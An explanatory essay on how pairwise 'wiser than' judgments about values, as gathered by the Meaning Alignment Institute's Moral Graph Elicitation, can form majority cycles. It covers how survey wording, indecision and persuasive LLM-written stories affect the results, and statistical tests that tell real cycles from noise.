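# Aggregating "wiser than" judgments about values when the comparisons form cycles

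## Comparing values by which is wiser, and how the comparisons can form a cycle

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act on goals that people would endorse. Developers need an alignment target, which is a data structure they can turn into an objective for training a model. A collection of human ratings or a written list of principles can serve as a target. Some researchers have proposed building one by asking many people which of two values is wiser to act on in a given situation, then combining their answers.

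Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's judgments into one group decision. Scholars in the field have long known that these judgments can form a majority cycle, in which one majority judges value A wiser than value B, another judges B wiser than C, and yet another judges C wiser than A. A developer who wants to train a model on the wisest value then has no clear choice, because for each of the three values, a majority thinks another is wiser.

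### Why ask which value is wiser

The proposal comes from the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation that received OpenAI funding to try out a democratic way of steering language models. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) begins by criticising existing alignment targets. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid labelers compare a model's outputs and the developer trains the model towards the ones they favour. An outsider who inspects the comparisons can't easily tell which values lay behind them. Constitutional AI replaces the labelers' comparisons with a short list of written principles, and one variant collects the principles from the public through pol.is, a website where participants vote on one another's statements. Anyone can read such a list, but the statements with broad support tend to be vague,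 such as "The AI should be fun", which was among the top-ranked.

Even for well-described values rather than loose statements, Klingefjord and colleagues rejected counting votes, averaging, and looking for values that people in opposed camps both support. Values depend on context. A single person in a city and a parent with a family of twelve may disagree only because their circumstances differ, and an average erases what each of them knows. People also revise what they care about as they meet new situations, so averaging would select "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge," and a vote count would give a revised value no more weight than the one it replaced.

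The paper uses the "wiser than" question to record that learning, and defines the relation for one person and one context at a time. A person judges value X wiser than value Y in a context if, having learned to choose by X, they no longer need Y there. X can make Y unnecessary by clarifying what mattered about Y, an idea the paper takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. X can also balance Y against other important concerns, which is closer to the work of the philosopher Ruth Chang.

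Judging X wiser is narrower than preferring X. The paper illustrates this with a question about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. Participants agreed that a parent who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity has become wiser, since both values aim to give the child a sense of achievement and igniting curiosity does this better. A parent who moves from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment has shifted focus to a different good. That parent may well prefer the new value, but the old one is still needed, so by the definition neither is wiser. The graph should then have no arrow between them. A missing arrow can therefore mean either that two values serve different goods or that nobody compared them.

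### Moral Graph Elicitation, step by step

Klingefjord and colleagues built a procedure around this question called Moral Graph Elicitation. It uses a set of scenarios and a group of participants to produce a moral graph, in which arrows connect short descriptions of values. Each arrow runs from one value to another that participants judged wiser in a stated context. A language model extracts the context from the scenario as a phrase, such as "When advising someone in distress".

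The first step is an interview by a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The participant picks a contentious question that a user might ask another chatbot, and says what that chatbot should consider when it answers. People usually start with a rule, a goal or a slogan, so the interviewer asks about a choice they made, what good thing the rule protects, or whom they admire for living that way. Each time, it steers them towards what they, or the person they admire, paid attention to.

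Their answers become a values card, a short written description of one value that lists what a person attends to when choosing by it. The card leaves out anything that is only a means to an end. For example, someone choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend will check that it is open and look for a place that allows some intimacy, but only the intimacy reflects what they cherish. The format also separates values that share a name. Honesty gets two cards if one person practices it by noticing the limits of their evidence and another by noticing whether their words feel true as they speak them.

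In the study that accompanied the method, 97% of participants arrived at a card. One participant began by telling a Christian girl who was considering an abortion that she would be committing murder. When questioned, this participant recalled a pregnancy scare of their own, and the interview ended in a card titled "Religious Adherence". The participant accepted the card but wanted the chatbot to apply it only to fellow Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The interviewer took the card anyway. So a card can omit a condition that its holder considers essential, and any later comparison of that card will omit it too.

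The software then merges duplicates. It keeps a pool of accepted cards, and when an interview produces a new one, it searches the pool for cards with similar content. A language model judges whether the new card and an old one describe the same value. Under the written criteria, two cards match only if a person following one would attend to exactly the same things as a person following the other, and the holder of each would feel that the other card captured what they care about. If the model finds a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits. Otherwise, the new card joins the pool. When the team checked these mergers with participants afterwards, 95% felt that the merged card represented them well.

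Participants then compare values by judging stories about a fictional person who used to live by one value and now lives by another. To produce these stories, GPT-4 first groups cards that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other. For a pair within a group, it identifies what both values were really about, what the second clarifies about the first, and how each item on the first card changes as a result. It then uses this analysis to write the story. The participant reads the story beside the two cards and answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether the person became wiser. Each participant judges three stories, which the software selects for closeness to the participant's own value.

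The stories help people apply an unfamiliar definition, but GPT-4 writes each one to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so a "yes" may partly reflect good storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. A "no" is also ambiguous, because the participant may think the fictional person became less wise, or may think the person only took up a different concern.

Finally, in the 2024 paper, an arrow goes into the graph where a majority agrees that one value is wiser than the other in that context. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the same trial, from October 2023, has a stricter rule. It lists four possible judgments, including one for values that are unrelated or parallel. The team discarded an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers scattered too widely across the four options.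 It also left out any arrow that would have closed a loop.

To find the winning values in each context, the team ran PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages by the links between them. If one participant judges A wiser than B and another judges D wiser than A, the first vote adds indirectly to D's standing. This relies on transitivity, meaning that if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B, then D is wiser than B. Transitivity fails most clearly when the judgments form a cycle. Klingefjord and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume some transitivity, that it seems to hold for at least one step, and that it needs more research.

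### The 2023 trial

For the case study, the team recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, a service that supplies research participants, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose among three deliberately divisive prompts. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave and do his homework. The third is a request to describe the weapons the January 6th rioters used. The median participant finished in 15 minutes.

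The result was a moral graph with 85 values and 100 arrows. With three stories each, 500 people could cast at most 1,500 votes, an average of at most fifteen per arrow. In the survey, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. The team also showed participants their own value beside two neighbours in the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one they had voted less wise, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. These answers are decent evidence that people accept the procedure, but weaker evidence about whether the graph as a whole has a sensible order, since each participant saw only a small part of it.

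Disagreement seems to have been rare. In the October 2023 count, 71 possible arrows had enough votes to qualify, and the team dropped two because participants disagreed about the direction. The 2024 paper gives a figure of about 4% for conflicts that the team could not resolve and left out, which leaves a model free to use its own discretion there. Klingefjord and colleagues credit the method for the low rate of disagreement. They say many conflicts disappear once people look past a slogan to the value behind it, or once each side says which context it has in mind, and others end when both sides accept a further value that balances their concerns. The grouping step probably contributed too, since GPT-4 proposed only pairs in which one value could plausibly be seen as an improvement on the other.

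The graph contained one small cycle, and the team ignored its arrows when aggregating. This is little evidence of how common cycles are. The paper predicts cycles wherever a question is fundamentally about who wins and who loses power, and admits, "Our process has no answer what to do with these cycles." It suggests either splitting the public into groups with separate personalised models or using another method, such as voting.

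### What the Institute has done since

The Meaning Alignment Institute announced plans to follow its 2023 trial with a graph covering 100 cases instead of three, with participants from around the world, and to fine-tune a version of ChatGPT on the result. It estimated that participants and computing for the global run would cost $50,000. By the 2024 paper, the team was fine-tuning a model on "a new, larger moral graph" and expected to know soon whether users liked it.

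The funded follow-up on the Meaning Alignment Institute's undated project list, *Research Applications*, is a "large-scale synthetic moral graph", meaning that a language model generates the data. The same list includes an unfunded proposal to build a graph for the debates over San Francisco housing. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord sought money for the synthetic graph on the grant site Manifund, promising an open model, a dataset and an academic paper. Klingefjord conceded that a moral graph might have to be bigger than expected before it improved on existing approaches.

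The Meaning Alignment Institute did release the model. *WiseLLama-8B* (2024) is a fine-tuned version of Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 8B. It marks the passages of its answers that draw on a particular value, so readers can see which consideration was at work. The original plan was for the public to choose these considerations by vote, but a chain of prompts chose them instead. The model has no accompanying paper. It shows that developers can train a model on values in the card format, but not whether a model trained on the winners of a public comparison would behave well.

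The later work is more about setting a research agenda. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) present the moral graph as one example of what they call thick models of value, structured descriptions that record the reasons behind a choice, whereas a preference ordering records only the choice. They note that Moral Graph Elicitation does not include using the winning values to generate or select a chatbot's answers. Their open research questions include whether the method can scale to larger and more diverse populations, and what formal guarantees are possible for democratic ways of aggregating values. In *Model Integrity and Character*, Klingefjord (2026) objects that the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude has no formal account of how values relate or how anyone should revise them. None of this work gives a rule for handling cycles. No post title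 in the Meaning Alignment Institute's newsletter archive, which runs to February 2026, suggests a second graph built from people's votes. The 2023 trial remains the main human evidence for the method.

### How consistent people produce a cycle

Klingefjord and colleagues decided against voting on values because it discards too much information, but a majority vote still determines each arrow in their graph. They suggest, without working the idea out, that information about how values fit together might overcome the impasses of social choice theory. That may be true, but as long as a majority decides each arrow, the graph is subject to the same puzzle as an election, which the French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet described in the late eighteenth century.

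Suppose three people rank three values, A, B and C, from wisest to least wise in the same context. Maya ranks them A, B, C. Omar ranks them B, C, A, and Tess ranks them C, A, B. Each pairwise comparison then has a two-to-one majority. Maya and Tess judge A wiser than B, Maya and Omar judge B wiser than C, and Omar and Tess judge C wiser than A. These majority judgments form a cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

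This happens because a different pair of people makes up each majority. Transitivity is a requirement on one person's judgments, so it need not hold across majorities made up of different people. A cycle in a moral graph therefore doesn't by itself show that participants misread the question or that the concept of wisdom is incoherent, though either may also be true.

The majority margin is the share of people who judge X wiser than Y minus the share who judge Y wiser than X. In the example, each margin is two thirds minus one third, or about 33 percentage points. People who answer "not sure" count in neither share, so if most participants are unsure about a pair, its margin is small even when the rest agree.

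Consistent individual rankings limit how strong a cycle can be. A person with a consistent ranking can accept at most two of the three claims "A is wiser than B", "B is wiser than C" and "C is wiser than A", because all three together form a cycle. The shares of people who accept each claim can therefore add up to at most 200%. Maya, Omar and Tess reach this limit, since two thirds of them accept each claim. If the shares in a real dataset add up to more than 200%, and the same people judged all three pairs, at least one person must have given circular answers.

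### The four-value example

A slightly larger example, with invented numbers, lets us try different aggregation rules on the same data. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many pairwise judgments into a ranking, a winner, a set of winners or a lottery. Four values, A, B, C and D, apply in one context. Each pair has 100 judgments, and nobody answers "not sure".

| Pair | Judge the first wiser | Judge the second wiser | Majority margin |
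|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 40 | 20 points for A |
| B and C | 70 | 30 | 40 points for B |
| C and A | 55 | 45 | 10 points for C |
| A and D | 55 | 45 | 10 points for A |
| B and D | 90 | 10 | 80 points for B |
| C and D | 60 | 40 | 20 points for C |

The top three rows form the cycle, with A judged wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A. D loses to all three, so it is outside the cycle. A Condorcet winner is a value that a majority judges wiser than each of the others in pairwise comparisons. This example has none, because every value loses to at least one other.

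The three claims in the cycle have 60, 70 and 55 supporters out of 100. These add up to 185%, which is below the ceiling for consistent people. In fact, 100 consistent people could produce the whole table. For example, 30 could rank the values ABDC from wisest to least wise, 25 could rank them BCDA, 20 CABD, 10 CDAB, 10 BDAC and 5 BACD.

The example also shows how much the result depends on the rule for drawing arrows. Under the simple majority rule of the 2024 paper, all six pairs get an arrow, and C's narrow win over A gets the same kind of arrow as B's large win over D. Ignoring the arrows of the cycle, as the team did, leaves A, B and C each above D but unranked relative to one another. It discards both B's 40-point margin over C and C's 10-point margin over A.

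The 2023 rule, which discards an arrow when a substantial minority disagrees with its direction, can give other results. If the team keeps arrows with up to 40% opposition, the rule removes the arrows for C over A and A over D, which breaks the cycle and puts A at the top. If the team allows only 30%, the remaining arrows are B over C and B over D, so B has the only wins and A has no arrows. The choice of threshold would therefore decide which value the model learns.

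Training a model on such a graph raises three difficulties. Majority judgments can form a cycle even when every participant is consistent, so the developer needs another rule for choosing among the values in the cycle. Most comparisons are missing, since 85 values make 3,570 pairs and the 500 participants could cast at most 1,500 votes. Participants who care which value wins may also vote strategically. Klingefjord and colleagues claimed robustness only for well-meaning people and left strategic voting for later work.

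## Asking the question: wording, context and room for doubt

In the four-value example, C beats A by 55 judgments to 45, and the cycle depends on that result. If A had won, it would have a majority over every other value. A result this close can change with how the developer asks the question, including which answers people may choose and the order in which the two values appear. A poor question can produce a cycle that isn't in people's considered views or hide one that is.

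### When neither answer fits

Many surveys about moral choices make participants pick one of two options. Suppose this is why nobody answered "not sure" in the example, and that of the 100 people who compared C with A, 40 judged A wiser, 30 judged C wiser, and 30 thought that neither value made the other unnecessary. If 25 of the last group pick C and 5 pick A, perhaps because C's card is better written, C wins by 55 to 45 and the cycle appears. With a "neither" button, A beats C by 40 to 30 and is the Condorcet winner.

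Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model why one person may have no clear answer. The person holds several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible and protecting family. Each priority ranks the possibilities consistently and has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. When the person compares X with Y, the model totals the weighted evidence for each. The sum of the two totals, r, measures how much evidence the person's priorities provide about the choice, and the difference, κ, measures how far that evidence favours one side.

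Two thresholds then determine the person's state of mind. If r is below the first threshold, the person is indifferent, as when a runaway trolley must hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If r reaches that threshold but κ is less than a set fraction of r, the person is in conflict, as when the trolley must hit either their mother or a thousand strangers. Otherwise, they can answer decisively.

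If both thresholds are 0.25, a person with totals of 0.45 for X and 0.40 for Y has an r of 0.85 and a κ of 0.05. This person is in conflict because κ is less than a quarter of r. A person with totals of 0.05 and 0 has the same κ but is indifferent, because r is only 0.05, which is below the threshold. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores, uses only the difference between the totals, so it gives both people the same slight lean towards X.

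Forcing such people to answer can make an individual's judgments circular. Someone who flips a coin for each pair among A, B and C will produce a cycle one time in four, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. More thoughtful methods can also produce cycles. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. One participant put years of life gained first and considered the number of dependents only if the years were close.

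Suppose "close" means within five years. Patient P would gain 10 years and has three dependents, Q would gain 14 and has two, and R would gain 18 and has one. P beats Q and Q beats R on dependents, but R beats P on years. The person's judgments form a cycle even though they applied one sensible rule throughout.

### Priorities about the whole pattern of decisions

Single comparisons can't reveal some priorities. Flanigan and Si illustrate this with two equally useful goods and two recipients, here called Ana and Ben. An egalitarian wants each of them to get one, and so would give the first good to Ana if Ben is getting the second, and to Ben if Ana is. But a question that only asks who should get the first good doesn't mention the second. The two considerations are equally strong and cancel out, so the answers don't reflect the priority. Flanigan and Si prove that in such cases no number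 of single comparisons can reveal how much weight the person gives to equality.

Suppose the person gives equality a weight of 90% and their own family 10%, and Ana is family. Only the family priority shows up in the answers, so an algorithm that learns from them would give Ana both goods. By the person's own weights, that outcome scores 0.1, while an even split scores 0.95. A similar distortion affects proportionality, the wish that each group should get a certain share. Someone who wants slightly more than half of the goods to go to one group may favour that group in every comparison, and the algorithm then gives it everything. Flanigan and Si add that priorities of this kind can make one person's answers cyclical.

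Participants in a moral graph could easily hold such priorities. One of them might want a chatbot to encourage faith in some conversations and doubt in others, so that it favours neither side across all its users. They couldn't express that wish when answering a question about one context. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities in words first and then using those to interpret their comparisons, though they leave the details to future work. The interview in Moral Graph Elicitation is similar, but a values card lists what to attend to in a single choice, so it would probably leave out a wish about the overall pattern.

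### Letting people report indecision

Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate the harm from forcing undecided people to answer. Each simulated person compared candidates for a scarce resource, described by five features, and an algorithm estimated the weight the person gave to each feature. They repeated this with 40 random sets of weights. When undecided, the simulated people flipped a coin, followed their most important priority that gave a clear answer, or chose the candidate most like themselves.

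The algorithm's estimates of the weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. On average, though, decisions based on those estimates lost only 0.5% of the achievable benefit when people flipped coins, 1.1% when they followed their top priority, and 2.6% when they favoured candidates like themselves. The worst single decision in each case lost 21%, 17% and 39%, respectively.

The authors then let the simulated people say that they were undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, an algorithm that used these reports lost only 0.03% of the achievable benefit on average after 25 questions. An algorithm that received forced answers lost 1.2%, even though the simulated people resolved their doubts in exactly the way it assumed. A third algorithm, which discarded the undecided answers, lost 1.8%. Reports of indecision help because they show that the evidence is either nearly balanced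 or scarce. Forced answers did better only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided most of the time.

These results assume that people report their doubts accurately. Real participants might click "undecided" to save effort, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. The algorithm also picked the most informative questions as it went, so a fixed questionnaire might gain less. And the simulations concern learning one person's weights, which is easier than combining the judgments of hundreds of people.

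Some evidence suggests that people would use the option. Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of the 20 kidney interview transcripts. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a compromise and a reframed option to 307 two-sided dilemmas, and people chose one of the additions about 60% of the time. Random clicking would have given 50%, so this is only a modest preference for the additions.

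Language models are a poor substitute for people when the question leaves room for indecision. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models rarely chose an option that expressed indecision, whether it said that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, or that they were too similar. Human indecision was spread fairly evenly across the scenarios. A synthetic moral graph, like the one the Meaning Alignment Institute has planned, could therefore look more decisive than a graph built from people's answers.

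### Answers that change from one day to the next

People may later change even a decisive answer. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants to choose between pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which were repeated in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of their features shuffled to make the repetition harder to notice. The researchers designed three of the six to be easy and three to be controversial. They analysed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which showed each repeated pair twice per session.

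In the second study, at least 99% of choices in each easy case went to the same patient, and individuals gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. In the controversial cases, the more popular patient received between 53% and 72% of choices, and individuals departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. In the first study, only one case divided people as much as the authors intended, and in that case individuals departed from their usual answer about 10% of the time.

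Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. In the most evenly divided case, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, against 9.1 for the usual choice. When a pop-up window let people go back, they did so less than 2% of the time. Answers changed most often when a person's other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. The instability also extended beyond the repeated pairs. The researchers trained a separate model on each of a person's sessions. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, while models of two different people agreed on 73%.

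Suppose someone really ranks three values A, B, C, but each of their answers has an independent 14% chance of being reversed. Their three answers will form a cycle about 12% of the time, usually because the comparison of A with C has flipped. If A and C are easy to tell apart and that answer flips only 1% of the time, the figure falls to about 3%. One person's circular answers are therefore weak evidence of circular views, especially among values that are close together. Across a group, changes in opposite directions partly cancel, but Boerstler and colleagues did not measure how much the group's overall judgment moved.

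A changed judgment is not always an error. Four of the 20 people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining their reasons. One had dismissed the hours a patient could work after the transplant, then decided that they were relevant to quality of life. Six of the 20 expressed uncertainty about their judgments. If a participant judges A wiser than B and B wiser than C, then reconsiders and judges C wiser than A, the cycle mixes opinions from before and after the change. Klingefjord and colleagues would presumably count the later judgment as moral learning and want to keep it. A developer could check whether a cycle arose this way if the software recorded the order of the answers, but not from a pooled count.

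### How much context to give

Several of Keswani and colleagues' participants said they needed to know more about the patients. The researchers point out that a person who assumes different details on different occasions will seem inconsistent. Contexts in a moral graph give even less detail. "When advising someone in distress" could bring to mind a bereavement, a failed exam or a divorce. Suppose everyone would rank the values A, B, C after a bereavement, B, C, A after a failed exam, and C, A, B in a divorce. If a third of the participants imagine each situation, their pooled answers form the same cycle as those of Maya, Omar and Tess, even though they all agree about every situation. A more specific question would remove the cycle.

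Contexts that are too narrow can hide a cycle. If people compare A with B in one context, B with C in a second and C with A in a third, no single context contains all three comparisons. To find out whether a cycle exists, a developer has to ask about all three pairs in the same context.

It is also unclear how closely participants attend to the context they are given. In the 2023 trial, Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants a mix of values written for their assigned scenario and for the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply in the assigned one. Participants picked 38.2% of the values written for that scenario and 38.3% of the others. They take this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations, which may be right. But the same numbers could also arise if participants were judging how appealing each value was and paying little attention to the scenario.

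### Stories that run in one direction

The direction of the stories in Moral Graph Elicitation can change which value comes out on top. In the four-value example, the arrow for C over A needs a story in which someone moves from A to C. If GPT-4 writes only the story from C to A, 45% of people say "yes" and no arrow appears. This removes the cycle and puts A on top, although a majority thinks C is wiser than A.

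If every story moves from a lower value to a higher one in some fixed order, every arrow points up that order and no cycle can form, whatever people think. GPT-4 can't have followed such an order throughout the 2023 trial, because the graph contained one small cycle. But it may have followed one in most of the stories, and the 2024 paper reports no test in which people read the same pair in reverse. This is another reason not to read much into how few cycles that graph contained.

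The writing may also sway people. Suppose any story adds 10 percentage points to the share who say "yes", raising agreement from 55% to 65% for the story from A to C and from 45% to 55% for the story from C to A. Both stories then get a majority, so the direction of the arrow depends on which one the model happens to write.

No study among these sources has measured the effect for stories about values, but research on other kinds of text suggests it could be real. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) cites experiments showing that arguments written by language models can persuade people at least as well as human arguments. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) cites work in which politically biased models shifted people's opinions and how they allocated resources. Telling a model to be neutral may not prevent this, since *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026)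 found that models rewriting people's posts changed the opinions expressed in them even when told to preserve the meaning. The opinions a model stated when asked directly were only moderately correlated with the bias it introduced (r = 0.41), so a developer can't rule out the problem by questioning the model.

The chatbot interview that comes before the stories could itself influence how people vote. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), brief conversations with three commercial models moved people's reported priorities towards personal concerns such as openness to change, and away from tradition and the welfare of others. The shift had faded by the next task, so a gap between the interview and the vote may reduce this influence.

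A simple check is to split the participants at random and show half of them the story from A to C and the other half the story from C to A. If x% of people judge C wiser, y% judge A wiser, and any story adds s points, the two halves say "yes" at rates of x + s and y + s. Subtracting the second rate from the first removes s and leaves x − y, the majority margin. In the example, 65 minus 55 gives C's correct margin of 10 points. If the two rates total well over 100%, as they do here, the stories must be inflating agreement, since nobody who applies the definition consistently can say "yes" to both.

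The subtraction works only if the two stories are equally persuasive. A model that writes more warmly about curiosity than about discipline would bias the result. Developers could check for this by having a second model or a person write some of the stories, and by showing another group the two cards with no story. Klingefjord and colleagues hope to replace generated stories with real ones from participants' own chats. That would reduce the model's influence, but people would still need to see each pair from both directions.

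### A question format and what it costs

A better question would begin with a specific situation, such as a user whose father died last week and who asks a chatbot whether to skip the funeral. It would then show the two values cards and offer four answers:

- Someone who had learned to choose by X would no longer need Y here.
- Someone who had learned to choose by Y would no longer need X here.
- Neither value makes the other unnecessary.
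- Not sure.

Half of the participants would first read a story from X to Y, and the other half would first read one from Y to X. Some would see the same pair again later.

Of all the parts of the question, the specific situation adds the most judgments. The four-value example takes 600 judgments for one context, so three contexts would take 1,800, more than all the votes in the 2023 trial. A developer can collect that many judgments only for a few important contexts, and has to accept vaguer contexts for the other comparisons or leave some pairs uncompared.

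Asking in both directions doubles the number of stories to write and check. It doesn't require more participants, because splitting the answers evenly between the two directions estimates the margin about as precisely as taking them all from one.

Flanigan and Si found almost no gain in learning speed from separating conflict from indifference, but "neither" and "not sure" call for different responses. "Neither" is a judgment about the values, and if most people choose it, the graph should have no arrow between them. "Not sure" describes the participant, and a developer who sees it often should add detail to the situation or ask someone else. Offering these options leaves fewer decisive votes, and the developer must also decide what counts as a majority. If A leads C by 40 to 30 and the other 30 people say "neither", A has 57% of the decisive votes but only 40% of all the answers.

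Repeating questions leaves fewer votes for new pairs. If 100 participants in a trial the size of the 2023 one each saw one pair twice, the repeats would take about 7% of the votes. But the developer would learn how often people contradict themselves, which any statistical test for cycles requires. The repeats should come days later if possible, so that people don't simply remember their first answer, but then some people won't return. Only 29 of the 82 people recruited for Boerstler and colleagues' second study answered everything in all ten sessions, though a single return visit would be much less of a burden.

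## Testing whether a cycle is real or noise

Even if a developer has asked the question well, the cycle among A, B and C in the four-value table might disappear with more judgments. The developer should find out how much of the cycle could be due to chance before choosing a rule to break it.

### Sampling error

Of 100 people, 55 judged C wiser than A. The standard error of a share p based on n judgments is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which here is about 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side, so C's true share could be anywhere from 45% to 65%. If opinion were evenly split, at least 55 of 100 randomly chosen people would still favor C about 18% of the time. A and C may well be tied, or A may be ahead.

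The interval for A over B runs from 50.4% to 69.6%, so its lower end is barely above 50%. The interval for B over C runs from 61% to 79%, well above 50%. Only people who pick a side count towards n, so if 30 out of 100 answer "neither", n is 70.

The cycle exists only if all three majorities are real, so the evidence for it is only as strong as the evidence for the weakest majority. If A and C were tied in the population and the other two shares were as in the table, a sample of this size would still show the cycle about 45% of the time. Even if 52% of people thought A wiser than C, the sample would show the cycle about 30% of the time.

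Resampling is another way to express the doubt. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of how worms choose between odours, uses this method. The researchers drew each preference 10,000 times from a bell curve centred on its measured value, with a width set by its standard error, and counted how often the three preferences were intransitive. The same method gives a cycle for A, B and C in about 83% of draws. A developer who expects cycles to be rare should put the probability that this one is real below 83%.

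The number of judgments needed to tell whether C's lead is real depends on how far its true share of the votes is from 50%. If the true share is 55%, the developer needs about 780 judgments for an 80% chance that the interval will exclude 50%. If it is 52%, that rises to about 4,900, and if the values are tied, no number is enough. In the 55% case, about 380 judgments would do if the observed share were exactly 55%, but the observed share will vary. It makes sense to decide beforehand how large a margin matters, collect enough judgments to detect it, and treat anything smaller as a tie. Adding votes in small batches and stopping once C's lead looks significant would produce too many false cycles.

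The 2023 trial could average at most fifteen judgments per arrow. With fifteen, a value needs about twelve votes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for its lead. Searching a large graph for cycles can also turn up false ones. Among 100 triples in which two majorities are solid and the third pair is really tied, two or three will pass the interval test by chance. Developers can guard against this by testing any cycle they find on new judgments.

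### Evidence for an order

A developer who fails to detect a cycle can't conclude that there is an order, because the sample may be too small to reveal a cycle. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the usual test by starting from the assumption that the majorities are not transitive and looking for enough evidence to reject it.

The test first measures how far each pair is from a tie. If a share x of the pair's n judgments goes one way, the measure is 2n[x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2(1 − x))]. With 100 judgments, this is 0 for an even split, 1.0 for 55 to 45, 4.0 for 60 to 40 and 16.5 for 70 to 30. Three values can form a cycle in two directions. For each direction, the developer adds up the measures for the majorities that point the other way, then takes the smaller of the two totals. If it exceeds 4.23, they can conclude at the 5% level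 that the three values have a consistent order.

For B, C and D, the smaller total is 20.5, which establishes the order B, C, D. For A, B and C it is 0, because the three majorities form a cycle. If the close vote had gone the other way, with A beating C by 55 to 45, the majorities would have formed an order, but the total would have been only 1.0. A would have needed at least 61 votes to establish that order. So from these 100 judgments per pair, the developer can't establish either a cycle or an order among A, B and C.

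For a larger table, the statistic is the smallest total over all triples, and Toyoda proves that the critical value stays the same however many values there are. In simulations with a true cycle of 60% majorities and 100 to 900 judgments per pair, the test never classified the cycle as an order in 2,000 runs. The test requires the same number of judgments for every pair, and Toyoda leaves tables with missing pairs to future work, so it can't yet be used on a typical moral graph as a whole.

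### Counting cyclic triples

In 1940, the statisticians Kendall and Smith proposed counting the triples whose majorities form a cycle. When every pair has a majority, each value's number of wins is enough to calculate this count. A transitive triple has exactly one value that beats the other two, and a cyclic triple has none. A value with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triples. Adding these up over all values gives the number of transitive triples, and the remaining triples are cyclic. In the example, A, B and C have two wins each and D has none, so three of the four triples are transitive and one is cyclic. If every pair has a majority and no triple is cyclic, there are no cycles of four or more values either.

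The number of cyclic triples has to be compared with the number expected by chance. Three arrows with random directions form a cycle one time in four, so random arrows among four values produce one cyclic triple on average, the same number as in the example. A count of zero would not have proved much either, since random arrows put four values in perfect order 37.5% of the time. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that this figure is only 0.24% with seven values. Ten values make 120 triples, of which about 30 would be cyclic by chance, give or take 5. A count of 10 would therefore be a strong sign of an order, but a count of 28 would be no sign of one.

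If each person has judged all three pairs, the developer can compare how often their individual answers are transitive with the same baseline. In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, Dechaume-Moncharmont, Freychet and colleagues (2013) tested whether female fish choosing among three males were transitive more often than the baseline of six times in eight.

Counting cycles is a weak test because it treats a 51% majority the same as a 90% majority. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and built two overlapping cycles into the data. A test based on the count detected the problem 7.8% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. A test based on how far the comparisons departed from what a single set of scores would predict detected it 81.8% of the time. The simulated comparisons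 were measurements on a continuous scale, and Singh and Davidov say a fully satisfactory version for yes-or-no judgments has yet to be developed.

### Models of consistent but variable choice

People disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves, so a test of consistency needs a model of how much variation to allow. Wasson and colleagues apply three such models to language models, but all three suit any table of pairwise shares.

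The fixed-order model assumes that there is one underlying ranking and that judgments departing from it are errors. It holds if some ranking agrees with at least half of the judgments on every pair. The four-value table doesn't meet this condition because no ranking agrees with all three majorities in the cycle. A stricter version requires the ranking to agree with at least 90% of the judgments on every pair, and only B over D reaches that level in the example.

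The mixture model, which Wasson and colleagues call the general random utility model, allows many rankings. Each judgment comes from a complete, transitive ranking, but the ranking can differ between people or between one occasion and the next. The shares must then satisfy the triangle inequality for any three values X, Y and Z:

P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − P(X over Z) ≤ 1

The reason is that any ranking with X above Y and Y above Z also has X above Z. For three values in a cycle, this gives the same 200% ceiling. The values in the table that come closest to the limit are A, B and D, which don't form a cycle. Since 60% judge A wiser than B and 90% judge B wiser than D, at least 50% must think both and therefore judge A wiser than D, and in the table 55% do.

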